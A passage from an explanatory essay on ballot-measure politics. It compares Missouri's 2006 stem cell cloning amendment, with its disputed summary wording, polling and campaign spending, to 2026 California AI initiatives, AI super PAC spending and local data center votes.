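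Smart wanted to add the word "reproductive" before "human cloning" on the ballot. The petitions could stay as they were, since they had the full text attached and recirculating them would have been a heavy burden. The ballot language used 91 words, so there was room for one more. The change would have helped only modestly, because voters would still have had to infer that another kind of cloning existed and that the measure allowed it. But the sponsors could hardly have called the word slanted, since their own brochure used the terms "reproductive cloning" and "therapeutic cloning."

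The majority had good reason to avoid ruling on what cloning is, but Smart's proposal did not require such a ruling. The two sides agreed on what Amendment 2 allowed, and one extra word would have alerted voters to it.

### How "repeal" became "change"

On September 4, 2007, Cures Without Cloning filed its rival amendment, which would have extended the ban to SCNT research. On October 10, Carnahan certified a summary that asked whether to "repeal the current ban on human cloning or attempted cloning" and to limit patients' access to stem cell research, therapies and cures. Voters who wanted a stricter ban would have read that the amendment repealed the existing one.

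The group sued nine days later. Carnahan replied that a new definition would replace the old one, in effect repealing the ban. Judge Patricia Joyce of the Cole County court found the summary insufficient and unfair and wrote another. She asked whether to "change the definition of cloning and ban some of the research" that voters had approved, and she left out patients' access. Carnahan and two taxpayers appealed.

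On May 2, 2008, the Missouri Court of Appeals agreed that "repeal" would confuse voters, because the measure added to the ban. But it held that Joyce could correct only the faulty words, so it restored the rest of Carnahan's summary and replaced "repeal" with "change." Smart again dissented in part and would have let Joyce's version stand.

The judges' correction did little to help the sponsors. They had found that the measure was meant to "expand the definition of cloning," but the verb they chose left it unclear whether the ban would grow or shrink. Immediately after it, voters would have read about limits on access to cures.

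Cures Without Cloning also accused Carnahan of favoring the other side, a claim the courts dismissed as premature. The suspicion had some basis, because Carnahan had adopted the sponsors' draft for a measure that protected SCNT, then described a measure against SCNT in terms its sponsors found hostile. But the 2007 proposal would have restricted research that was legal in Missouri, and the appeal court found it fair for the summary to say so.

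May 2 was a Friday, and Missourinet reported that the group would have had to submit about 150,000 signatures by that Sunday. It also reported that the group could not file again until after the November election, for a vote in 2010. The lawsuit and the drafting of the summary had taken 241 of the 243 days between the filing and the deadline. The group could have collected signatures with Carnahan's October wording on every page, but it would have been asking opponents of cloning to sign a petition described as repealing the ban, and a later change of wording might have put those signatures in doubt. The sponsors of Amendment 2 did not have this problem because the official wording was their own and stayed in place while their opponents sued.

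Missouri judges have since become more willing to rewrite summaries. In a case about six abortion-rights initiatives, the Court of Appeals held that a trial judge could write new language because removing the secretary's partisan wording had left "largely unworkable summary statements," the ACLU of Missouri reported. Legislators responded in 2025 with a law that gave the secretary three attempts at a summary before a judge could fix it, according to News From The States. The state Supreme Court struck down the law on procedural grounds in January 2026. KCUR (2026) reported that the plaintiff had objected partly to the added expense and delay.

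The disputes continued through the year. *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (Hancock, 2026) describes rewrites on abortion and redistricting and Republican complaints that the courts were overstepping. In August, Secretary of State Denny Hoskins rejected an initiative with more than 330,000 signatures and replaced the ballot title he had already certified for it (Hancock, *Missouri secretary of state sued for rejecting amendment*, 2026). The state Supreme Court ordered the measure onto the November ballot under its original title, according to The Missouri Times.

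### How wording changes support

The best evidence on the word "cloning" comes from an experiment by Kathy Hudson and colleagues at the Genetics and Public Policy Center in Washington. They asked more than 2,000 Americans whether they approved of taking stem cells from cloned embryos, using the word "cloning" for half of them and "SCNT" for the other half. Approval was 29% with "cloning" and 46% with "SCNT," according to New Scientist's *Biologists want to drop the word 'cloning'* (2006). If the researchers divided the sample at random, the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about four points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

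The term "SCNT" didn't help people tell research from reproduction, although biologists had hoped it would. When Hudson's team asked about making babies, replacing "cloning" with "SCNT" also raised approval, from 10% to 24%. Most respondents had probably never heard of SCNT and were less alarmed by a technical term.

Polls that changed more than the name produced even wider differences. Several results below come from the Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls*. The 2008 figures come from Levin's *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates* (2008), which analyzes a telephone survey of 1,003 adults for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, where Levin directed the bioethics program.

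| Subject of the question | Pollster and date | Support or accept | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research in general | Ethics and Public Policy Center, February 2008 | 69% | 19% |
| Research on stem cells from human embryos | Gallup, May 2006 | 61% | 33% |
| "Therapeutic cloning" | Charlton Research, June 2004 | 59% | 35% |
| "Human cloning technology" to develop new treatments | Virginia Commonwealth University, November 2006 | 45% | 51% |
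| "Human cloning technology" to create embryos for stem cells | Virginia Commonwealth University, November 2006 | 35% | 57% |
| Cloning embryos to pursue cures | Ethics and Public Policy Center, February 2008 | 32% | 57% |
| "Human cloning," with no purpose given | Gallup, May 2006 | 8% | 88% |

Different pollsters asked these questions in different years, so small gaps in the table mean little. The two Virginia Commonwealth questions are easier to compare because both date from the month of Missouri's vote. Support was ten points lower when the question mentioned embryos and stem cells. *Poll: Public understands less about research cloning*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, suggests that those words had negative associations, while "new treatments" had positive ones. The Charlton question also stressed benefits. It described therapeutic cloning as a way to help find cures, according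 to *Public opinion on medical technologies derived from stem cell research*, a National Science Foundation table.

Levin's survey suggests a reason for such large swings. Only 17% of respondents called themselves very familiar with stem cell research. While 54% agreed that the harm from the diseases outweighed the harm of destroying embryos, 62% agreed that an embryo is a developing human life that scientists should not destroy. Since these figures total 116%, at least 16% of respondents agreed with both statements. Levin was a critic of embryo research, and his cloning question favored that view by describing the alternative as "more ethical ways" of obtaining the same cells. But his general finding matches Matthew Nisbet's review of more than 150 polls, which found that support depended heavily on how pollsters worded the question, according to Ohio State University.

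None of these polls tested a ballot summary, and Missourians had months of campaigning to form a view. Still, the Gallup figure shows why the phrase "ban human cloning" was useful to the sponsors of Amendment 2. The amendment combined a ban that nearly nine in ten Americans would probably have welcomed with protection for research on which they were divided.

### Whether the summary misled Missourians

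Larry Weber of the Missouri Catholic Conference said in *The 'Clone-Me' State* (National Catholic Register, April 2007) that most voters had thought they were voting to ban human cloning. Cindy Suddarth, an opponent of abortion, had planned to vote yes because she thought Amendment 2 was "a pro-life measure," but a meeting before the election changed her mind. Connie Farrow, a spokeswoman for the amendment's sponsors, rejected the idea that Missourians were "too stupid to know what they were doing."

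Weber offered no survey of voters, and the opponents' account of the campaign counts against him. Austin Ruse, who managed their campaign in its last month, said that Amendment 2 led by 25 points in mid-October and lost almost all of that lead in three weeks, once opponents made the debate about cloning. If Ruse is right, many voters had heard what opponents meant by "cloning" before they voted.

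The full text was also public. Missouri law provides for a longer explanation at polling places, with no 100-word limit, although Smart had seen no evidence that many people would read it. Suddarth's case supports both sides, because the summary misled her but the campaign corrected her mistake in time.

Some of the confusion probably hurt the amendment. Smart pointed out that people who favored SCNT might vote no because they feared that a ban on "human cloning" would stop it. The Register's article described Amendment 2 as authorizing state funding for embryonic stem cell research, although the measure committed no money. Ruse listed state funding among the issues that had helped opponents, so some Missourians may have voted no because of a funding provision that the amendment did not contain.

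The claim that the summary misled a majority therefore has little support. But Amendment 2 passed so narrowly that an ambiguous phrase could easily have misled enough people to decide the result. Nobody knows, though, whether more people voted yes by mistake than voted no by mistake.

### The official titles of California's AI measures

Californians proposed five initiatives on AI for the November 2026 ballot. *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* (Wolffe, 2025) identifies those behind them, including James Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media; OpenAI; and Alexander Oldham, a resident of Point Richmond. Common Sense Media and OpenAI began with rival measures and merged them in January 2026. The table lists the names sponsors chose for their measures beside the attorney general's titles.

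| Sponsor | Sponsor's name for the measure | Official title |
|---|---|---|
| Steyer | California Kids AI Safety Act | Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products. Prohibits Smartphones in Schools. |
| OpenAI and Common Sense Media | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots. |
| Oldham | California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act | Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies. |
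| Oldham | California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act | Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development. |

The attorney general kept the idea of safety in the titles of the children's measures but removed "accountability" and "protection" from Oldham's. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* became the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), although the summary under that title describes a new AI Safety Commission and a duty to submit safety plans. "Safety requirements for large AI companies" would have been just as accurate, and probably more attractive to voters. Oldham's other measure also covered AI risks and help for displaced workers, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations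 and Nonprofits* (2026).

The two children's measures got nearly the same title despite important differences. The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025) summarizes Steyer's original, which would have barred companies from distributing certain companion chatbots to children. According to the Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), the merged measure called for companies to take "reasonable steps" against harmful content and undergo yearly audits. CalMatters (2026) reported that the merger had also dropped the smartphone ban. A person asked to sign the second petition would have had to read past the title to learn that the chatbot rules were weaker.

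OpenAI's original proposal, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025), shows why states don't leave the summary to sponsors. It was presented as a law to protect users, and its findings stated that "opponents of AI" were trying to block a statute from earlier that year. Most of its rules repeated that statute. A clause near the end would have voided Steyer's measure if both passed and OpenAI's got more votes. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the existing statute, called the initiative deceptive. The attorney general never had to decide how much of this to tell voters, because an amended filing replaced the text with the merged *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*.

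An official title can also omit the reason for a measure. Poornima Ramarao, the mother of a former OpenAI employee, filed the fifth proposal to reverse OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a more traditional company. The attorney general titled it *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities*. The title mentions neither OpenAI nor AI, and the California Attorney General's summary (2026) mentions AI only in a sentence about approving new capabilities. Missouri's judges would probably have found the title fair, since it matches what the measure would do. Like the summary of Amendment 2, the title is accurate but leaves out the matter in dispute.

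Hudson's experiment is a weak guide to how such titles would affect a vote. "SCNT" gained support because it was unfamiliar, while "child safety" and "regulates" are familiar terms. Californians had also used AI products, whereas Missourians had no direct experience with human cloning.

Time is a closer parallel, because drafting a title used up much of the petitioning period without anyone having to file a lawsuit. Steyer filed on October 22, 2025 and could not collect signatures until the official title arrived on December 26, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors*. The merged measure got its title on February 10. The state suggested handing in petitions that needed only a sample check by April 17, which left 66 days to collect 546,651 valid signatures, about 8,300 a day. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability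 Commission Initiative (2026)* records that Oldham's public benefit measure, cleared on February 4, did not reach the ballot.

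## Coalitions and campaign money

Sponsors usually pay people to collect signatures when time is short. The sponsors of Missouri's Amendment 2 paid a Michigan petition company almost $1.3 million between November 2005 and May 2006, or about $4 per signature, according to the Associated Press' *$4 million paid to pro signature gatherers* (2006). Nearly all of the sponsors' money came from one married couple, but the alliance behind the measure was much broader.

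### Who stood on each side

The Missouri Coalition for Lifesaving Cures brought together university and business leaders, scientists and patient advocates. More than 100 patient and medical groups had joined by the election, according to *Missouri stem cell amendment will boost research* (JURIST, 2006), a commentary from the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City. Two prominent Republicans who opposed abortion, Governor Matt Blunt and former senator John Danforth, backed the amendment and said it would help the state's economy. Danforth, an Episcopal priest, had argued that cells in a laboratory dish were not the moral equals of people with terrible diseases.

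The opposition organized mainly through churches. The Catholic Church, the Missouri Baptist Convention and Missouri Right to Life campaigned against the amendment. A few scientists joined them. Richard Chole, a professor of medicine at Washington University in St. Louis and a board member of Missourians Against Human Cloning, accused the supporters of promising Missourians "a pot of gold at the end of the rainbow" (Zagier, 2006).

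In California, supporters of Proposition 71 relied more on investors. Robert Klein, a real estate developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign, and nearly 40% of the money it raised came from venture capitalists, according to California Healthline's *Venture Capitalists Among Largest Donors to Campaign*. The opposing committee's name, Doctors, Patients and Taxpayers for Fiscal Responsibility, stressed public spending, but more than half of the opponents' money came from conservative Christian organizations and churches. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)* also lists a Catholic foundation among the opponents.

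### Objections from supporters of abortion rights

Some opponents worried about the women who would supply eggs for SCNT, though they had no objection to destroying embryos. To collect several eggs at once, a doctor gives a woman hormone injections for a week or more and then removes the eggs with a needle. In some women the ovaries swell and fluid leaks into the abdomen, and severe cases can be life-threatening. A fertility patient accepts that risk in the hope of having a child, but a woman who donates to research gets no medical benefit. Hwang's group in Seoul used more than 2,000 eggs without producing any stem cell lines from cloned embryos.

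Judy Norsigian, who co-wrote the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, supported abortion rights but opposed Proposition 71 because some of the research it would fund required women to provide eggs. Research on surplus embryos from fertility clinics didn't raise the same problem, because the women had already provided the eggs for their own treatment.

Payment was the hardest part of the dispute. Poor women would be the most likely to take the risk if researchers paid for eggs, but few women might volunteer without payment. Harvard researchers reported in 2011 that recruiting unpaid donors had proved impractical. California allowed agency-funded researchers to reimburse donors' expenses but not to pay them, while New York decided in 2009 to let state-funded researchers pay up to $10,000.

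Missouri's amendment banned the sale of eggs for stem cell research, although Cathy Ruse, a spokeswoman for Missourians Against Human Cloning, denied this in Wolken (2006), *One couple dominates stem cell donations*. The ban did have generous exceptions. Researchers could reimburse a donor's costs, including lost wages, and the ban did not cover what fertility clinics pay their donors.

Others on the left objected to how California would spend the money. The Center for Genetics and Society said on its *campaign website opposing Proposition 71* that it supported properly regulated embryonic stem cell research, but that the measure handed public funds to interested parties "insulated from public accountability." The concern had some basis, since Klein, who had led and helped pay for the campaign, went on to chair the new agency's board.

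These critics gave the opposition a secular argument, but there is little sign that they moved many votes. Proposition 71 won by 18 points.

### What the campaigns raised

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that governments may not cap donations to ballot measure committees, so a single donor can pay for almost an entire campaign. In Missouri, James and Virginia Stowers did so. Both had survived cancer, and they had founded the Stowers Institute with a fortune from their investment firm. By mid-October 2006 the coalition had raised $28.74 million, about $28 million of it from the Stowerses, while opponents had raised $1.2 million (Reynolds, 2006, *Millions more in funds for Missouri for stem cell research amendment*). Missourinet's *campaign spending on stem cell ballot initiative soars* (2006) reported that the contest had already drawn 50% more money than Missouri's U.S. Senate race.

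Later totals are less lopsided. The National Institute on Money in State Politics' *2006 Ballot Measure Overview* (2007), which draws on state filings, lists $32.6 million for the amendment out of $36.7 million for both sides, leaving about $4.1 million for the opponents. It attributes $26.8 million to the Stowerses, or 82% of the supporters' money. The October reports credited them with more, perhaps because some of their money reached the campaign indirectly, as the Associated Press' *Stem cell group raises $4.4 million for statewide vote* had noted early on.

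The California totals in the table come from the Institute on Money in State Politics' *Taking the Initiative* (2006). The last four rows are calculations from the filings and the vote counts.

| | California, 2004 | Missouri, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by supporters | $25.6 million | $32.6 million |
| Raised by opponents | $665,000 | $4.1 million |
| Yes votes | about 7.0 million | 1,085,396 |
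| Supporters' money per opponents' dollar | $38 | $8 |
| Supporters' money per yes vote | $3.65 | $30 |
| Opponents' money per no vote | $0.14 | $4 |
| Margin of victory | about 2.15 million votes | 50,800 votes |

The California Stem Cell Report (2005) quotes a *Los Angeles Times* figure of $34.7 million in spending by California's supporters, who had a debt of almost $6.5 million after the election. The spending comes to just under $5 per yes vote, still about a sixth of the Missouri figure.

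Dollars per yes vote is a poor measure of what it costs to change someone's mind, because most yes voters would have voted that way without seeing an advertisement. It is more useful to ask how many voters each campaign's spending had to win over to decide the result. Missouri's amendment would have failed if 25,400 yes voters had voted no, so the supporters' $32.6 million was decisive if it won over at least one voter for every $1,283. California's campaign would have had to win over more than a million people, or one for every $32 it spent. Advertising could therefore easily have decided the vote in Missouri, while Proposition 71, once on the ballot, would probably have passed with a much smaller campaign.

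### What the money bought

The petition company's fee for getting the measure onto the ballot was about 4% of what Missouri's supporters eventually raised. The supporters spent millions on television, radio, newspaper and billboard advertising, and hired separate consultants to reach Republicans and social conservatives, Democrats and labor unions, and active and retired members of the military. Many of the advertisements featured patients, such as Jeff McCaffrey, a 22-year-old former Air Force Academy cadet who could not walk after a car accident. George Connor, a political scientist at Missouri State University, told Zagier that featuring patients worked far better than explaining SCNT.

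The supporters' spending did not produce a safe margin. A *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* poll put support at 64% in January 2006, according to Zagier. Support then fell to 62% in June, 58% in September and 51.2% on election day, throughout the period when the supporters were spending most heavily. The opponents raised most of their money after mid-October, in the same weeks when, according to their campaign manager, the amendment lost almost all of its lead. Late advertising may have caused the drop, or donors may have given because the race was already tightening.

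Political scientists have had the same difficulty with ballot campaigns in general. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups could often block an initiative by spending against it but had much less success in passing one. *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), by John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser, argued that such findings understate the effect of sponsors' money, because sponsors spend more when they expect a close vote or a defeat. After adjusting for this in California votes from 1976 to 2004, it found that spending on either side had a strong effect.

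Both accounts are compatible with expensive failures. In 2003 and 2004, supporters of 16 measures to expand gambling raised $113.9 million, while opponents raised $64 million, and only seven measures passed. Supporters of California's Proposition 70, one of the failures, raised $30.1 million, but it won less than a quarter of the vote. Tobacco companies outspent health groups by nearly four to one in Nevada in 2006 and still lost a vote on smoking restrictions. Missourians rejected a tobacco tax on the same day they approved Amendment 2, although the tax's supporters had raised slightly more than its opponents.

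In 2006, Stephen Bing, a Hollywood producer, gave $49.6 million to California's Proposition 87, almost twice what the Stowerses gave in Missouri. The measure would have taxed oil production to pay for alternative energy. Oil companies supplied nearly all of the $94.2 million raised against it, and it lost with 45% of the vote. The Stowerses had no opponent of that kind, because no industry stood to lose money from stem cell research. Sponsors of an initiative to restrict AI companies should expect opposition more like what Bing faced.

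Outspending the amendment's opponents didn't persuade them to accept the result either. The Associated Press (2006) reported strong support for the amendment in St. Louis, Kansas City and their suburbs. St. Louis city, St. Louis County and Jackson County together gave it a lead of about 134,000 votes, so the rest of Missouri must have voted against it by more than 80,000. The day after the vote, state senator Matt Bartle, who had sponsored bills to outlaw SCNT, said that "the battle has only begun." Opponents could also blame their loss on the funding gap. Carl Landwehr, who ran an anti-abortion advertising group, had complained before the vote that the gap prevented a fair debate.

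The Stowerses' critics suspected a financial motive, but the institute was a nonprofit and the couple did not own it. Their spokesman said they wanted the institute's scientists to work without fear of prosecution. Reynolds doubted that this alone explained why they gave so much to a measure that mostly protected existing practice. He suggested that they also wanted to help elect a Democratic senator who supported research cloning, or to show politicians elsewhere that a heartland state would vote for it. He asked how many other states had benefactors like the Stowerses. Michigan had one in 2008, when Alfred Taubman, a shopping mall developer, was the leading donor to the campaign for embryo research.

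### Why New Jersey voted no

In November 2007, 53% of New Jersey voters rejected a $450 million bond measure for stem cell research, even though the state had legalized the research, including SCNT, in 2004. Governor Jon Corzine, a Democrat and former investment banker, campaigned for the measure and put some of his own money into the campaign. Catholic bishops and New Jersey Right to Life opposed it on moral grounds. New Jersey was already heavily in debt, and the state chapter of Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, attacked the borrowing.

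Moral opposition is unlikely to explain all of those votes. In Gallup's 2006 poll, a third of Americans opposed research on stem cells from human embryos. If New Jersey voters resembled the country, about 20 of the 53 percentage points came from people with no settled objection to the research. This estimate is rough because turnout was low and committed opponents were probably more likely to vote, but it suggests that cost mattered.

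A no vote also had milder consequences in New Jersey than in Missouri. Rejecting Amendment 2 would have left the research exposed to Missouri legislators who had been trying to criminalize it. In New Jersey the research would remain legal whatever the result, so a voter could favor it and still refuse to pay for it.

Dislike of debt does not fully explain the vote, however. On the same ballot, New Jerseyans approved $200 million in bonds to preserve open space and farmland. California had also approved more borrowing per resident, about $84 against the $52 proposed in New Jersey. Californians voted in a presidential year, after a lavish campaign about cures, and New Jerseyans may have been less willing to borrow for uncertain research than for land. The new method of making stem cells from skin did not affect the New Jersey vote, because it was announced two weeks later.

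### The AI super PACs

The largest sums in AI politics in 2026 went to candidate races rather than ballot measures, through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million by August.

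Two rival networks handled most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. OpenAI separately pledged money for its children's measure in California. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

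The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a state AI law, although it took place in a congressional primary. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in Manhattan's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future got the result it wanted while spending less, but its donors' preferred policy gained very little from the seat because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may still have warned other state legislators that writing an AI law could keep them out of Congress.

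The networks became more cautious afterward. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline." AI super PACs spent $79 million in total across 68 House and Senate seats, and Stan reports that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

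The results don't fully support Altman's verdict. Republicans did badly across the country in November, so many of these candidates would probably have lost even without any connection to AI. A high success rate would also have proved little, because a super PAC can achieve one by backing favorites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modeled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92%. According to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

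Companies also spent on races for state legislatures, which write most AI law. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in legislative races, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Outside spending on those races exceeded $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. It is harder to tell whether this spending succeeded than whether a ballot campaign did, because a ballot campaign needs a majority vote on a single text, while a donor to a legislative race may be satisfied with a quiet amendment a year later.

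The AI industry is also more divided than stem cell researchers were. No major laboratory financed the campaign against Missouri's Amendment 2, but a leading AI company is funding advocacy for stricter AI rules. This gives supporters of regulation resources that the amendment's opponents never had. But it exposes them to the charge that their donor has an interest in the outcome, which the amendment's opponents made against the Stowerses.

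### Data centers on local ballots

Voters had a more direct say on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3. Some of these would have helped developers, although CNBC described them all as proposals to restrict construction. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by what they would have done.

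| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data centers or expressed opposition | 27 | All passed |
| Allowed data centers or expressed support | 13 | All failed |
| Required extra review of industrial projects, including data centers (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

The 27 successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Nine measures nationwide were only advisory.

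These results count against the idea that doubtful voters will protect AI companies by voting no. Counting Harwood's, voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions. But residents were deciding about a construction project near their homes, and Trapnell lists concerns about water, electricity, noise and land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also stresses utility costs and pollution. Few of these voters needed an opinion on catastrophic risk or training thresholds. The towns weren't typical either, because opponents tend to petition where a project has already caused anger. Opposition does extend beyond these towns, though. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

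Opposition to data centers crosses party lines more easily than positions on most other AI questions do. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned against data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organizer who said rural counties resented giving data centers tax breaks while their schools closed. The super PACs also fund candidates of both parties, and each network has a Republican and a Democratic arm.

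The stem cell alliances also crossed party lines, but they held together only on particular questions. Danforth opposed abortion but supported SCNT. Norsigian, who supported abortion rights and opposed SCNT, could join Catholic bishops against Proposition 71 without wanting to ban research on surplus embryos. Data center opponents may divide in the same way over a law on frontier developers. Someone who votes against a data center because of the electric bill has no particular reason to care whether its owner reports safety incidents within 72 hours.

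## Ballot measures as a way round a legislature and as a threat to it

The sponsor of an initiative may want voters to pass a law that legislators will not, or may use the prospect of a vote to push legislators to pass it themselves. The sponsors of the stem cell initiatives all sought a vote. OpenAI's initiative on children and chatbots never reached a vote, but eight months after its final text was filed, California's governor signed a law on the same subject that shares some of the initiative's wording.

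### Why stem cell researchers went to the voters

Missouri legislators repeatedly introduced bills to make SCNT a crime, but none became law, so Amendment 2 protected researchers from a ban that might pass later. Governor Matt Blunt could have vetoed a ban, but only while in office. A scientist planning ten years of work in Kansas City had to consider every legislature Missourians might elect in that time. Bargaining could not have removed the risk, because legislators cannot bind their successors.

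California's legislators supported embryonic stem cell research but had not funded it. In 2002 they passed state senator Deborah Ortiz's bill declaring the research legal, including research with SCNT. Ortiz then proposed a bond measure to pay for the research, but the proposal stalled in 2003 during a budget crisis. Robert Klein and a group of patient advocates took up the idea and wrote Proposition 71.

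Californians would have had to approve the borrowing either way, but Ortiz's version first needed a two-thirds vote in each house, and legislators would have settled its terms. Proposition 71 avoided that vote and, more importantly, let Klein's group write the details, including the design of the new agency.

Companies have used initiatives in the same way. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart helped pay for the $200 million campaign for Proposition 22. CalMatters reports that the measure effectively exempted them from a state law that would have required them to give their drivers full employment benefits.

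In Florida, supporters and opponents of embryonic stem cell research circulated competing constitutional amendments at the same time. The supporters' amendment would have required the state to spend $20 million a year for ten years on the research. The opponents' amendment would have forbidden state spending on experiments that destroy a live human embryo. The Florida Supreme Court, which reviews initiatives before a vote, cleared both texts in 2007, but neither qualified for the November 2008 ballot. Either would have needed 60% of the vote to pass, which none of the five statewide stem cell votes reached.

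### How signatures become bargaining power

In California, a measure with enough valid signatures does not formally qualify until 131 days before the election, which in 2026 meant June 25. Under a 2014 law, its sponsors can withdraw it at any time before then. Before that law, they could not withdraw a measure after submitting the signatures, so they had nothing to offer legislators just when a vote became likely. Klaus and colleagues call the change an "offramp" that gives sponsors a chance to compromise.

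On one day in June 2018, sponsors withdrew two ballot measures in exchange for legislation. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, withdrew a consumer privacy initiative after legislators passed a privacy law. Soft drink companies withdrew a measure that would have made it harder for local governments to raise taxes, after legislators banned new local soda taxes until 2031. The rule that allows these withdrawals works equally well for reformers and industries, provided they can pay for signatures.

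A made-up example shows why a company would bargain. Suppose an initiative has an even chance of passing and would cost the company $200 million if it passed, plus $50 million to fight. The company's expected loss is $150 million, so it gains by accepting any bill that costs it less. The sponsors also gain if they value the bill more than an even chance of their full measure, minus the cost of their own campaign. Collecting signatures makes a vote more likely, which raises the amount the company will pay to avoid one.

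Such a deal is possible only if each side can give up part of what it wants. People negotiating a chatbot law can compromise on hours of use, the size of fines or the right to sue. Missouri's two camps disagreed about whether anyone should be allowed to create and destroy a cloned embryo, so they had much less room to compromise.

### From a veto to a merged initiative

The California sequence began with AB 1064, a bill written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit conversation. Senators narrowed the bill considerably, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). OpenAI's lobbyists and other technology groups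 still opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors off these tools altogether. He instead signed state senator Steve Padilla's narrower SB 243, which required companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign."

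The legislature passed AB 1064 but the governor vetoed it, and he cannot veto an initiative that voters approve. On October 22 James Steyer of Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act, an initiative that went further than the vetoed bill. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* lists its provisions, including outright bans on certain chatbot behavior, four risk levels for children's AI products, mandatory safety audits and a right for injured minors to sue.

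OpenAI filed its rival measure in December. If both measures passed, the one with more votes would prevail. The company could therefore defeat Steyer's measure, even if a majority voted for it, by winning more votes for a milder one that also promised to protect children.

The two sides announced on January 9, 2026, that they were merging their measures. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Steyer cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger protections. The merged measure left out the original's ban on letting minors use chatbots capable of erotic talk. It also left out families' right to sue, and only the attorney general would enforce the new rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

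From the start, the sponsors presented the measure partly as a way to push the legislature to act. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) promised to seek protections "by quick action in the legislature or by the voters in November." Lehane and Steyer indicated they might withdraw the measure if lawmakers acted soon, according to a news report reposted by MEXC.

Common Sense Media said it had written the merged text. But the sponsors submitted it as an amendment to OpenAI's December filing, through the same election lawyer. California lets the person who files a measure withdraw it, so OpenAI's side had the legal power to call off the vote.

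### A statute, not a constitutional amendment

News reports disagreed about what the merged measure would change, but CalMatters and KQED both described it as an amendment to the California Constitution. CalMatters reported that it would need 874,641 signatures. Padilla objected that putting the rules in the constitution would make them unnecessarily hard to update.

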